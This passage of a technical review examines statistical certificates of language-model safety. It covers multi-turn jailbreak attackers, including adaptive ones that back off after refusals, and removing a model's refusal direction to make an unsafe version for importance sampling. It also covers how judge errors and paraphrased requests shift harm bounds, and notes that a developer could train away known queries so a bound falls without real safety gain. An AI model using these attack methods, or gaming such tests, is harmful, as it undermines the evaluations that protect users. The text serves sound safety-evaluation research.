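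Medians also don't show the worst targets, but the paper's comparison with a simpler test shows that some were well above the median. Wang and colleagues sent all 100 queries to each model one at a time, recorded the share that obtained a harmful answer, and counted the specifications whose lower bound exceeded that share by more than 0.05. For Claude Sonnet 4, 11 of the 112 chemical and biological specifications did. Each target appears in only four specifications, so these 11 cover at least three of the 28 targets. A lower bound above 0.05 requires at least seven harmful conversations in 50, so each of these targets reached seven against at least one attacker, while the median target produced only one. A regulator would want to know whether these targets concern warfare agents or drug laboratories.

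The contrast is greater for Nova Premier, whose lower bound passed this test in 52 of the 112 specifications, involving at least 13 targets. Its medians correspond to only one to three harmful conversations in 50. If both sets of figures are right, the model's conversations almost never turned harmful for about half the targets and did so fairly often for the rest. Wang and colleagues' description of its risk levels as "consistently low" would then be accurate only for the targets where harm was rare.

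With 272 intervals per model at 95 percent confidence, up to 14 can be expected to miss the true probability. These misses have little effect on the overall picture, but they can mislead anyone who singles out the best or worst target. To be 95 percent confident that all 272 intervals hold together, a tester can divide the permitted error rate by 272 (the Bonferroni correction). Fifty harmless conversations would then support an upper bound of about 0.17 instead of 0.071.

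The models' rankings are also hard to interpret because DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, which have the highest bounds, wrote some of the test queries. On average, these two models supplied about two thirds of the people and books that the researchers kept. A model may be more likely to answer questions in its own wording, or these two may have weaker safety training. Comparing results for queries by different writers would help to separate these explanations. The intervals remain valid because they apply to the queries actually used.

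None of the four distributions represents an attacker who already knows which queries work. Suppose that one of the 100 queries always obtains a harmful answer and the other 99 never do. The random attacker includes that query in 5 percent of its conversations, so a test of 50 conversations would typically find two or three harmful ones. The resulting interval would be similar to those of the safest models in the table, but an attacker who had found the query would succeed every time. The distributions also do not represent ordinary use, because every conversation is an attempt to reach a dangerous target, so a harm rate of 32 percent in the test does not mean that 32 percent of users' conversations are harmful.

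### Conversation length and fixed attack lists

Wang and colleagues used the targeted-path attacker on one randomly chosen target and varied the number of queries. Longer conversations generally raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They made little difference to the bounds for gpt-oss, or to those for Mistral Large, which already failed often in short conversations.

Part of this effect comes from the definition of the event. A conversation counts as harmful if any answer does, so each further turn is another chance to fail. For the random attacker, adding turns cannot lower the probability of harm, because the first five turns of a ten-turn conversation follow the same distribution as a five-turn conversation. When the path must end near the target, adding turns could lower the probability, because the added queries come at the beginning and could make the model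 more cautious as well as more compliant. In either case, an upper bound for five turns doesn't extend to ten.

Other settings mattered less in similar tests on one target. The bounds changed only modestly when the query set grew from 50 to 150 queries, the adaptive attacker's weight varied between 1.5 and 3.5, or the similarity limits for joining queries changed. Ten repetitions of one experiment also gave similar bounds. This suggests that the bounds are fairly stable for attackers of the same general type, though one target is weak evidence.

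The researchers also compared certificates with two fixed lists, one of which was the set of 100 queries, each sent on its own. On cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the rate for single queries by more than 0.05 in 157 of 160 specifications for DeepSeek-R1 and in 95 of 160 for Claude Sonnet 4. Wang and colleagues take this to show that single-turn tests substantially underestimate risk. But the certificate counts a harmful answer in any of five turns. If each query independently had a 10 percent chance of obtaining a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in five queries would be 41 percent, even if the conversation had no effect on the model.

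Their other list is a fairer comparison. It has the same 100 queries in 20 fixed conversations of five, one for each person or book. Far fewer lower bounds exceeded the rate for this list by more than 0.05:

| Model | Chemical and biological (of 112) | Cybercrime (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Nova Premier | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 22 |
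| Mistral Large | 30 | 38 |

This criterion is demanding because a lower bound from 50 conversations can be well below the observed rate, so the table misses many smaller differences. But the paper doesn't count the cases in which the fixed list exceeded the certificate's upper bound, and the random attacker had jailbreak text that the list lacked. The researchers say that the baselines are not directly comparable. The figures still show that random conversations sometimes expose weaknesses that a list of 20 misses, mainly in models that are already weak.

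### From a probability to a number of dangerous sequences

Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of certificates with an example interval from 0.4 to 0.6. They infer that at least $0.4\times n$ of the $n$ possible sequences can trigger a catastrophic answer, where $n$ can be as high as $100^5$, or ten billion.

This step works if every sequence is equally probable. Each sequence then contributes at most $1/n$ to the total, so at least 40 percent of them must have some chance of causing harm. The random attacker meets this condition for the order of its queries. It never repeats a query, so it chooses from $100\times99\times98\times97\times96$, or about nine billion, sequences.

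The inference fails for the other attackers. A path attacker draws the last query with probability 1/100 and then, at each of four steps backwards, chooses evenly among the unused neighbours of the current query. If $m_t$ is the number of unused neighbours when the attacker stands at $v_t$, the probability of a path is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{1}{m_4}\cdot\frac{1}{m_3}\cdot\frac{1}{m_2}\cdot\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

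A path with five unused neighbours at every step is therefore 10,000 times as probable as one with 50 at every step. A harm probability of 0.4 could come from a small number of very probable paths. Sequences that don't follow the graph have zero probability, so the certificate does not cover them. For the adaptive attacker, the probabilities also depend on what the tested model refuses, so two models are tested on different mixtures of conversations.

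A lower bound of 0.4 means that the assumed attacker succeeds in at least 40 percent of conversations, at the stated confidence. This rate is usually more useful for judging danger than a count of sequences, most of which nobody would try.

### Writing the attacker as a program

Because the bound depends so much on the assumed attacker, testers need a precise way to specify and change that attacker. Chaudhary and colleagues designed their specification language, Lumos, partly for this purpose, and their opening example is C3LLM's path attacker. A three-turn version takes 12 lines of Lumos.

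The program begins with a graph of queries and a command that sets the confidence level, the number of trials and the method for computing the interval. It then draws one query at random, a second from the first's neighbours, and a third from the second's neighbours, excluding any already used. It sends the three to the model in order, each time with the conversation so far, and passes every answer to the judge. The last line records whether all three answers were safe. Lumos repeats these steps for the requested number of trials and computes the interval.

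To make the attacker adaptive, the programmer stores in the graph how similar each query is to the target and adds a condition to the line of code that draws the next query. A simple detector checks the model's answer for stock refusal phrases. If it finds one, the program draws a neighbour less similar to the target. Otherwise, it draws one more similar.

Writing the attacker this way makes small differences easier to see. The Lumos program chooses the opening query first and works forwards, while Wang and colleagues choose the last query first and work backwards. Both methods can produce the same paths, but with different probabilities. Chaudhary and colleagues describe an adaptive attacker that always steps back after a refusal, but C3LLM's attacker only gives such steps more weight. These variants may well yield similar bounds, but strictly speaking each needs its own certificate.

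Lumos starts each trial from the same state, and Chaudhary and colleagues require the same of outside tools. The judge, for example, must open a new session for each trial, must not reuse stored responses, and must not change during the test. Lumos cannot correct a judge that mislabels answers, and Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the judge's accuracy.

Rewriting an attacker takes few resources compared with running it. Chaudhary and colleagues found that waiting for the tested model took 99 percent of the computing time. They also argue that a short program lets safety researchers and policymakers who are not engineers inspect what a certificate covers. But if the attacker is published, a developer could train its model to refuse the known queries. The bound would then fall even if the model remained just as likely to answer the same questions in other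 words.

### Narrower attackers and newer models

All four C3LLM attackers choose at random, so their bounds describe average success. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, instead consider the worst attacker within a narrow class. In their experiments, this attacker starts from a reference message at each turn and may change up to five characters. They seek a lower bound on

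$$\rho_k=\inf_{\nu}\Pr\left[\text{the conversation stays safe for all } k \text{ turns}\right],$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the permitted attackers and $\inf$ means the lowest value that any of them can force. This covers an attacker who knows exactly which characters to change, but not one who rephrases the question. Liu and colleagues state that their formal guarantee excludes attacks on the level of meaning, which are the kind that C3LLM simulates.

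Worst-case bounds also weaken quickly as a conversation grows. If a model is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least 0.95 at each turn, multiplying the per-turn bounds gives a guarantee of only 0.60 for ten turns, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50. Liu and colleagues improve on this by grouping similar conversation states and bounding the risk within and between groups. In their worked example for 20 turns, the guaranteed probability of staying safe rises from 0.122 to 0.243, which is still too low to be reassuring. In their experiments, they estimate one set of the required quantities by sampling rather than deriving it from the model, so their worst-case claim is weaker than the formula suggests.

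Much stronger attackers than these exist. Liu and colleagues cite X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack with success rates of 96 to 98 percent against leading models of its time. A program that writes each message in response to the last answer could serve as a C3LLM attacker if the tester fixes the program in advance. Wang and colleagues' framework allows such a program, but their main tests use only queries written beforehand, so their low upper bounds offer little assurance against one.

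As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a C3LLM-style certificate for a model released in 2026. The six models that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest closed models that Liu and colleagues tested are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability of harm for one given prompt, not for a distribution of conversations. Research on the subject continues, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying the risk from agents that act in sequence, cites C3LLM.

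Researchers have computed intervals for newer models in other fields. *HealthCraft* (2026), a test environment for emergency medicine, reports safety-failure rates of 27.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 (95 percent interval 24.1–31.3) and 34.0 percent for GPT-5.4 (30.3–37.9). A failure means that the model missed at least one safety-critical requirement of a medical task, so these rates don't measure how the model answers someone seeking a weapon. Anyone could run C3LLM's tests on a current model that accepts the queries.

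## How the definition of a harmful answer changes the bound

Each C3LLM interval bounds how often the judge, GPT-4o, flags a conversation. This equals the rate of dangerous conversations only if GPT-4o makes no mistakes. Every certificate depends on its judge in this way, and a different judge, or a stricter rule for the same judge, can produce a very different bound from the same 50 conversations.

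### Four kinds of judge

The simplest way to judge whether an answer is harmful is to check it against a word list. Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) calls this a weak proxy, because an answer can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. But a word list always gives the same text the same label, which makes it convenient for computing exact bounds.

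Most researchers now use a language model as the judge, which applies written instructions to the request and the answer. Some judges give a single verdict. StrongReject screens out refusals and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, while JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. A model can label tens of thousands of answers, but its mistakes may follow a pattern. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that judges weight completeness, politeness and formatting more heavily than factual correctness or safety. It also cites research on models whose deceptive answers sound harmful enough to fool a safety classifier.

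A human expert can recognise when a plausible procedure gets one essential step wrong, but experts are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. A practical test, such as running a program to see what it does, comes closest to establishing whether an answer works, but such tests are safe for only some harms.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers. Suppose the judge catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Flagged answers then consist of caught harmful ones, $ps$, and false alarms, $(1-p)f$, so the flagged rate is

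$$q=ps+(1-p)f=f+(s-f)p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

The correction works if $s$ is larger than $f$, meaning the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

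Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers ($s=0.9$) and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones ($f=0.01$). If it flags 2 percent of all answers, the true rate of harmful answers is $p=(0.02-0.01)/(0.9-0.01)\approx0.011$, and nearly half of the flagged answers are false alarms. With this judge, the flagged rate is higher than the true rate when the true rate is below about 9 percent, and lower when it is above that, because missed answers then outnumber false alarms.

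A certificate needs bounds as well as an estimate. False alarms can only raise $q$, so $p$ is at most $q/s$. The tester can therefore get an upper bound on $p$ by dividing the upper bound on the flagged rate by $s$, without knowing $f$. The lower bound does require $f$. Since $s$ cannot exceed 1, $p$ is at least $(q-f)/(1-f)$. For example, if the judge wrongly flags 7.6 percent of harmless answers, a lower bound of 0.554 on the flagged rate gives a lower bound of 0.517 on the harmful rate.

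### How often model judges agree with people

Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. People labelled the 400 answers in the first set, which includes refusals, as failed, partly successful or successful attacks. The second set has 330 answers and no refusals, and people considered 73 of the answers successful attacks. JADES did best, agreeing with people on 92.3 percent of the first set and 95.2 percent of the second. It wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the harmless answers in the first set and 3.9 percent in the second. The first set might have favoured JADES because the same researchers built both, but JADES also did best on the second.

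When harmful answers are in the minority, a judge can agree with people on most answers and still often be wrong about the ones it flags. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people on 85.5 percent of the second set, but only 64.7 percent of the answers it flagged were successful attacks. Mu's figures imply that the judge caught 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged 30 of the other 257 answers. If only 1 percent of answers had been harmful, a judge with the same error rates would have been right about 6 percent of those it flagged.

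The best evidence on chemical, biological and cyber harms comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to score each answer on three scales: compliance with the request, relevance to it, and the share of expected harmful details the answer contained. An answer counted as harmful only if it passed the threshold on all three. Members of FAR.AI's red team, who specialise in attacking models, labelled 600 answers for comparison. Where two people labelled the same answer, their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance).

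The judge agreed with the human labels on 89 percent of all answers but missed 23.6 percent of the harmful ones. The table shows its errors in the three domains, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The last column shows the upper bound for a test of 50 conversations with nothing flagged, corrected for these errors by dividing the usual bound of 0.071 by the lowest value of $s$ in the interval.

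| Domain | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Upper bound after 50 trials with none flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 33.3% (22.7–45.9) | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.13 |
| Chemistry | 19.0% (10.0–33.3) | 7.6% (3.3–16.5) | 0.11 |
| Cyber | 11.4% (5.0–24.0) | 0.0% (0.0–4.0) | 0.09 |

The judge missed the largest share in biology, where a missed answer could matter most. The table may understate how much the judge misses, because Timm and colleagues chose about as many flagged answers as unflagged ones for people to label for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a test where the judge flags far fewer than half of the answers, unflagged answers make up a larger part of the total. If harmful answers are as common among them as among the unflagged answers people labelled, the judge misses a larger share of the harmful answers than the table shows. To measure $s$ properly, testers need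 to draw answers without regard to the judge's verdict, or reweight the results.

The human labels were also uncertain. In a blind recheck of the 84 answers on which the judge and the original labeller disagreed, reviewers reversed 18 of the human labels. They didn't recheck answers on which the two agreed, so any shared mistakes remained.

Wang and colleagues report no error rate for GPT-4o as C3LLM's judge, describe no human check of its labels, and don't correct their intervals for its mistakes. *CIPHER* (2026) audited GPT-4o on a different task, which was to find security flaws in code written by models. GPT-4o agreed with experts on 85.65 percent of the cases in a sample of 210 outputs. According to *CIPHER*, the remaining errors mainly affect absolute rates and matter less for comparisons between models. This suggests that judge errors are a bigger problem for C3LLM's certificates,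 which report absolute rates, than for its rankings.

False alarms also add up over the five answers in a C3LLM conversation. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 250, independently each time, it would flag about one harmless conversation in 50. Claude Sonnet 4's typical result on chemical and biological targets was one flagged conversation in 50, so false alarms alone could account for it. They are much harder to accept as the full explanation for DeepSeek-R1's result against the random attacker, about 35 in 50, because GPT-4o would have had to wrongly flag about a fifth of harmless answers.

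### When harmful answers are rare

Suppose one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. Among a million answers, the judge will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most about one harmful one. The flagged rate is then about one in a thousand, and more trials will not bring its upper bound below that.

In principle the tester could subtract the false alarms, but that requires knowing $f$ very precisely. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for the uncertainty. They test whether a model's failure rate is below some limit $\varepsilon$, using $n$ answers that only the judge has labelled and a smaller calibration set that people have labelled too, with $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless answers. Let $q_\varepsilon=f+(s-f)\varepsilon$ be the flagged rate of a model exactly at the limit. At 95 percent confidence,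 the model passes if its flagged rate is below

$$q_\varepsilon-1.645\sqrt{\frac{q_\varepsilon(1-q_\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}+(1-\varepsilon)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}},$$

where $s$ and $f$ are estimates from the calibration set. The three terms under the root allow for chance in the main test, in the estimate of $s$ and in the estimate of $f$. Feng and colleagues find that a test with estimated error rates is considerably less likely to pass a safe model than one with known rates. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from the same three sources of uncertainty. They also recommend a small pilot to find out whether further human labels should go to harmful or harmless answers.

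These methods suit fairly common failures. One of Feng and colleagues' main illustrations uses a limit of 25 percent, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. When harm is rare, the last term under the root dominates. With $s=0.9$, $f=0.01$ and a limit of one in a thousand, people would have to label about 34,000 harmless answers to give even a perfectly safe model a 50 percent chance of passing. Without an automated judge, they could certify the same limit by labelling 2,995 answers and finding no harm.

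Having people check the flagged answers takes far less effort. In the example with a million answers, one person could check the roughly 1,000 flagged answers in about 17 hours, at a minute each. If none were harmful, the upper bound on confirmed harm would be 3.7 in a million. Dividing by $s=0.9$ to allow for missed answers gives about 4.1 in a million.

This bound relies heavily on $s$, which is hard to measure for a safe model because it gives so few harmful answers. In Timm and colleagues' final labels, none of the 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were harmful. Testers therefore have to estimate $s$ on answers from weaker models or stronger attacks and assume that it is the same for the safer model. If the safer model's harmful answers are subtler or in an unusual format, the judge may miss more of them. Labelling a random sample of unflagged answers avoids the assumption,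 but it takes nearly as many human labels as a test without an automated judge.

The false-alarm rate may not carry over either, because some harmless answers are much easier to label than others. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used StrongReject's trained scoring model as the judge to estimate probabilities of harm near one in 10,000. They define risk as the probability that the judge classifies an answer as harmful, so their estimates include false alarms. For about 82 percent of the queries they put to one model, Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged none of 10,000 answers. False alarms must be extremely rare on those answers, probably because most were plain refusals. On Mu's second set, which left out refusals, even JADES wrongly flagged about one in 26 harmless answers.

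### Partial, complete and correct answers

A perfectly accurate judge still needs a rule for how much help makes an answer harmful. Suppose an expert grades 50 answers to requests for a weapon procedure. Fifteen contain at least some of the requested information, five of these are complete, and only one is both complete and correct. The same 50 answers then support three different 95 percent intervals:

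| What counts as harmful | Harmful answers | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any useful part of the procedure | 15 | 0.179–0.446 |
| A complete procedure | 5 | 0.033–0.218 |
| A complete and correct procedure | 1 | 0.001–0.106 |

Published judges differ on how complete an answer must be to count as harmful. JailbreakRadar's judge counts incomplete, indirect or fictionalised answers if they make useful progress towards the request, while JailMeter's requires a sufficiently complete answer. Mu counted partly successful attacks as successes when comparing the judges. Angell and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.75 on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, which excludes answers scored in the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues don't say how complete an answer must be for C3LLM's judge to flag it, although they note that models sometimes give incomplete or confused answers.

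A broad rule, which counts partial answers as harmful, is better for supporting a claim that a model is safe. Every complete and correct procedure contains useful parts, so an upper bound on partial answers also covers the worst answers. A broad rule also offers some protection against an attacker who collects fragments from several conversations, none of which would count under a strict rule. A strict rule, which counts only complete and correct answers, is better for supporting a claim that a model is dangerous, because a high lower bound on such answers can't be dismissed as a collection of vague hints. Testers can report both bounds if the judge grades each answer instead of recording only yes or no.

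### Running code and grading a synthesis

A tester can run a program on an isolated computer and observe whether it copies files, records keystrokes or breaks into a practice target. This can settle whether the code works, which a judge that only reads the code may get wrong. But the test can be too strict, because a program may fail due to a missing library or an outdated setting that an attacker could fix in a minute. The tester therefore has to decide how much repair to allow.

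Working code is not necessarily harmful. Attackers can use programs that scan networks or exploit known flaws, but defenders use the same programs to find weaknesses in their own systems. If every working program counts as harmful, the bound also covers legitimate security work. A judge can look for signs of malicious intent in the conversation, but an attacker can leave those out. The better solution is to choose target queries with little legitimate use. Timm and colleagues tried to do this for half of their requests by asking experts whether each one could be made to sound benign without changing its substance.

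Testing answers about chemical and biological weapons in practice would usually mean making something dangerous, so testers have to rely on expert grading. An answer may look thorough and still omit a necessary step or contain an error that makes the procedure fail. Timm and colleagues required technical answers to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to check, but no expert checked their accuracy. They cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made a model's answers less capable, and a newer study that found this effect disappearing as models improve. Errors in the answers are therefore a poor reason to assume that a high rate of flagged answers is harmless.

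Two experts rated each technical request in Timm and colleagues' test, and their ratings diverged most on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial and educational ones. They largely agreed that the biology and cyber requests were feasible and clearly aimed at misuse. A certificate for chemical risks should state how many experts graded each answer and how they resolved disagreements. If one expert would flag 2 percent of the answers and another 6 percent, that difference may exceed the statistical uncertainty in a large test. Even a correct and complete procedure may be useless to someone who lacks the skill to follow it, and only uplift trials with real people can measure how much it helps them.

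## Bounding failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling

Even with a perfect judge, a tester learns little by sampling answers from a well-defended model. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in ten million times. A tester who samples 10,000 answers has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no harm. In that case, the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0 to 0.00037, so it includes zero and its upper bound is about 3,700 times the true rate. Rates this low can still matter because, as Angell and colleagues point out, a failure rate of one in a million means one harmful answer a day on average at a million requests a day.

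Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers and add up their exact probabilities to get a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimate that probability by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Both methods deal with one prompt at a time, and neither improves the upper bound.

### Adding up harmful branches

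The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The tree has one branch for each token the model could write first, each of these branches divides again at the second token, and so on. The probability of a branch, like that of a complete answer, is the product of its token probabilities.

Nazeri and colleagues assume that once the beginning of an answer is harmful, the answer stays harmful whatever follows. The full probability of that branch then counts as harm, and the search can stop there. Let $x$ be the prompt and $F$ the set of harmful branches found so far, none of which continues another. The probability $p$ of a harmful answer satisfies

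$$p\;\ge\;\sum_{y\in F}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{|y|}P(y_\ell\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1}),$$

where $y_\ell$ is the branch's $\ell$-th token and $|y|$ its length. The branches do not overlap, so the sum counts nothing twice, and any branch that the search missed could only raise the total.

For example, suppose a model begins its answer with a compliant phrase with probability 0.001 and then names a forbidden item with probability 0.02. This branch has probability 0.00002. If a second branch, with a different opening, also names a forbidden item and has probability 0.00001, the true probability of harm is at least 0.00003. At that rate, ordinary sampling would take about 33,000 answers on average to find one failure.

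The search needs guidance because most branches lead to refusals. Nazeri and colleagues guide it with the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model and take the difference between the two groups' average activations. This gives a direction associated with harmful answers. They score each unfinished branch higher if its activations point in this direction, if it is short, and if it is probable.

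A program repeatedly takes the branch with the highest score, extends it with each of the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens, and submits each result to the judge. Halfway through the computing budget, it starts extending promising branches with only the most probable token at each step, until the answer becomes harmful or reaches 128 tokens. A badly chosen direction can waste the search, but the bound still holds because the direction affects only which branches the program examines.

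### What the exact bounds came to

In the main test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive and checked its answers against a list of three chemical names. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 0.052 for their probability, while the search gave a proven lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. The table shows this test and five others, all run at temperature 1.0 with sampling limited to the ten most probable tokens.

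| Request | Model | Harmful share of samples | Clopper–Pearson interval | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0–0.052 | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Explosive | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0–0.064 | $1.3\times10^{-17}$ |
| Explosive, for a stated peaceful use | Phi-4 | 0 | 0–0.264 | $2.3\times10^{-14}$ |
| Wi-Fi intrusion | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0–0.092 | $7.9\times10^{-10}$ |
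| Wi-Fi intrusion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.047 | 0.006–0.161 | $5.2\times10^{-16}$ |
| Bank robbery | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.086 | 0.024–0.207 | $4.2\times10^{-9}$ |

The intervals are wide partly because each method had a budget of 1,000 tokens. An upper bound of 0.052 corresponds to about 69 sampled answers, and Phi-4's upper bound of 0.264 corresponds to 12. A larger sample would have narrowed the intervals considerably. But if the true rate in the main test is close to the proven 4 in 10 million, finding one failure by sampling would take over two million answers on average.

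The last two rows show how loose an exact bound can be. Sampling found harm in 5 to 9 percent of answers, yet the bounds from the search were millions to trillions of times lower because a model can express the same harmful content in an enormous number of ways. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of only about 2 in 10 billion, so even thousands of such answers would have a negligible total probability. The method works best when a few short, fairly probable openings lead to most of the harm. In one test, the search found that the model tended to give harmful answers after an odd opening token that was improbable but still among the top ten.

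The bounds also hold only for the sampling settings used. In the main test, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the bound to about $4\times10^{-19}$. For the explosive request to Llama 3.1 8B, sampling from 20 candidate tokens instead of ten raised the bound from $1.3\times10^{-17}$ to $2.2\times10^{-7}$. A developer who publishes such a bound therefore has to state the settings, and the bound does not cover users who can change them.

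Word lists suit this method because a forbidden word, once written, remains in the answer. A judge that looks for a complete and correct procedure may not suit it, because a model could set out a procedure and then contradict it. But the lists also flagged answers of little use to an attacker. One answer to the explosive request listed the explosive itself, under another name, as an ingredient. In the Wi-Fi test, the list flagged an answer that warned against illegal hacking and then named a general-purpose networking tool. The proven bound of 4 in 10 million therefore applies to the probability that certain words appear, and it provides little evidence about how often the model would help with a weapon.

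### Exact upper bounds

A tester can also add up the probabilities of the harmless answers and subtract the total from one, which gives an exact upper bound on the probability of harm. *BEAVER* does this by always extending the most probable unfinished answer, and it counts any answer still unresolved as possibly harmful.

This is difficult because an answer that begins harmlessly can still become harmful, so the tester has to check each answer to its end. A model can also phrase a refusal in a great many ways. To prove a harm rate below one in a million, the tester would have to confirm that answers making up 99.9999 percent of the total probability are harmless.

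*BEAVER* is far from bounding such rare failures. In tests of Qwen3-4B with answers of at most 32 tokens, the average unresolved probability was 0.15 for insecure code and 0.18 for toxic text, even at the most thorough setting. Both figures are more than twice the upper bound of 0.071 that 50 samples with no failures would give, although *BEAVER*'s bounds hold with certainty rather than at a confidence level. The search stops when every unfinished branch has a probability below a chosen cutoff. Making the cutoff ten times smaller took five to seven times as much computation and reduced the unresolved probability by only about a fifth to two fifths.

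The gap fell to 0.011 for code and 0.036 for toxic text under less random settings, with a temperature of 0.7 and sampling limited to the few most probable tokens. A developer who fixes these settings for all users could certify the model under them, but one in a hundred is still a high rate for serious harm.

*BEAVER* also compares its method with the guided search by Nazeri and colleagues at a roughly equal budget. On four sets of 50 prompts, *BEAVER* proved that between 8 and 47 prompts per set had more than a 10 percent chance of a bad answer, while the guided search proved this for between 6 and 20. This favours *BEAVER* for common failures, but it doesn't settle which method is better at finding failures with a probability of one in a million, where a search that ignores the direction of harm may spend nearly all its effort on refusals.

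### Sampling from an unsafe version

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate rare events. The tester samples from a distribution in which the event is common and gives each result a weight to correct for the change. Angell and colleagues apply it to harmful answers by making an unsafe version of the tested model. If $P$ is the probability of an answer under the original model and $Q$ its probability under the unsafe version, the estimate from $k$ unsafe samples $y_1,\dots,y_k$ is

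$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version once in ten, and that every harmful answer is 1,000 times as probable under the unsafe version. Out of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is $50\times0.001/500$, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers.

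To make the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compare the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove from the activations as the model generates text. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but also makes the unsafe version less like the original, so the weights vary more. They can limit this variation by drawing each token from a blend of the two models, and by using the unsafe version only for the opening tokens and the original for the rest. They choose the strength of these adjustments on a tenth of the queries and use the same settings for all of them.

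The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to ordinary questions, and found that the reduction in samples was larger for rarer behaviour.

These comparisons are a limited check. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary samples per query as the reference and left out queries for which those samples contained no harm. A single harmful answer in 10,000 has a Clopper–Pearson interval from about 0.000003 to 0.0006, so the reference is very uncertain for the rarest failures it can detect. Some published estimates are much smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and ordinary sampling cannot confirm them.

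### Repeating and rewording a request

Before estimating any probabilities, Angell and colleagues measured how many more queries get a harmful answer when they are repeated. They gave five open models 313 harmful queries from the StrongReject benchmark, without jailbreak text. The queries cover many kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud and harassment, and most fall far short of catastrophe. The table shows the share of queries that got at least one harmful answer, first with one answer per query, generated by always choosing the most probable token, and then with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query.

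| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B appear equally safe, and Phi-4 only slightly safer, when each model answers each query once, but the three differ widely after 10,000 answers per query. The 10,000-answer figures are sensitive to judge error, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63 percent of queries whose answers were all harmless.

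Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of harm. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each query, without trying to trick the tested models, and estimated the probability of harm for each. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 0.28 with the worst paraphrase. For Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 0.19.

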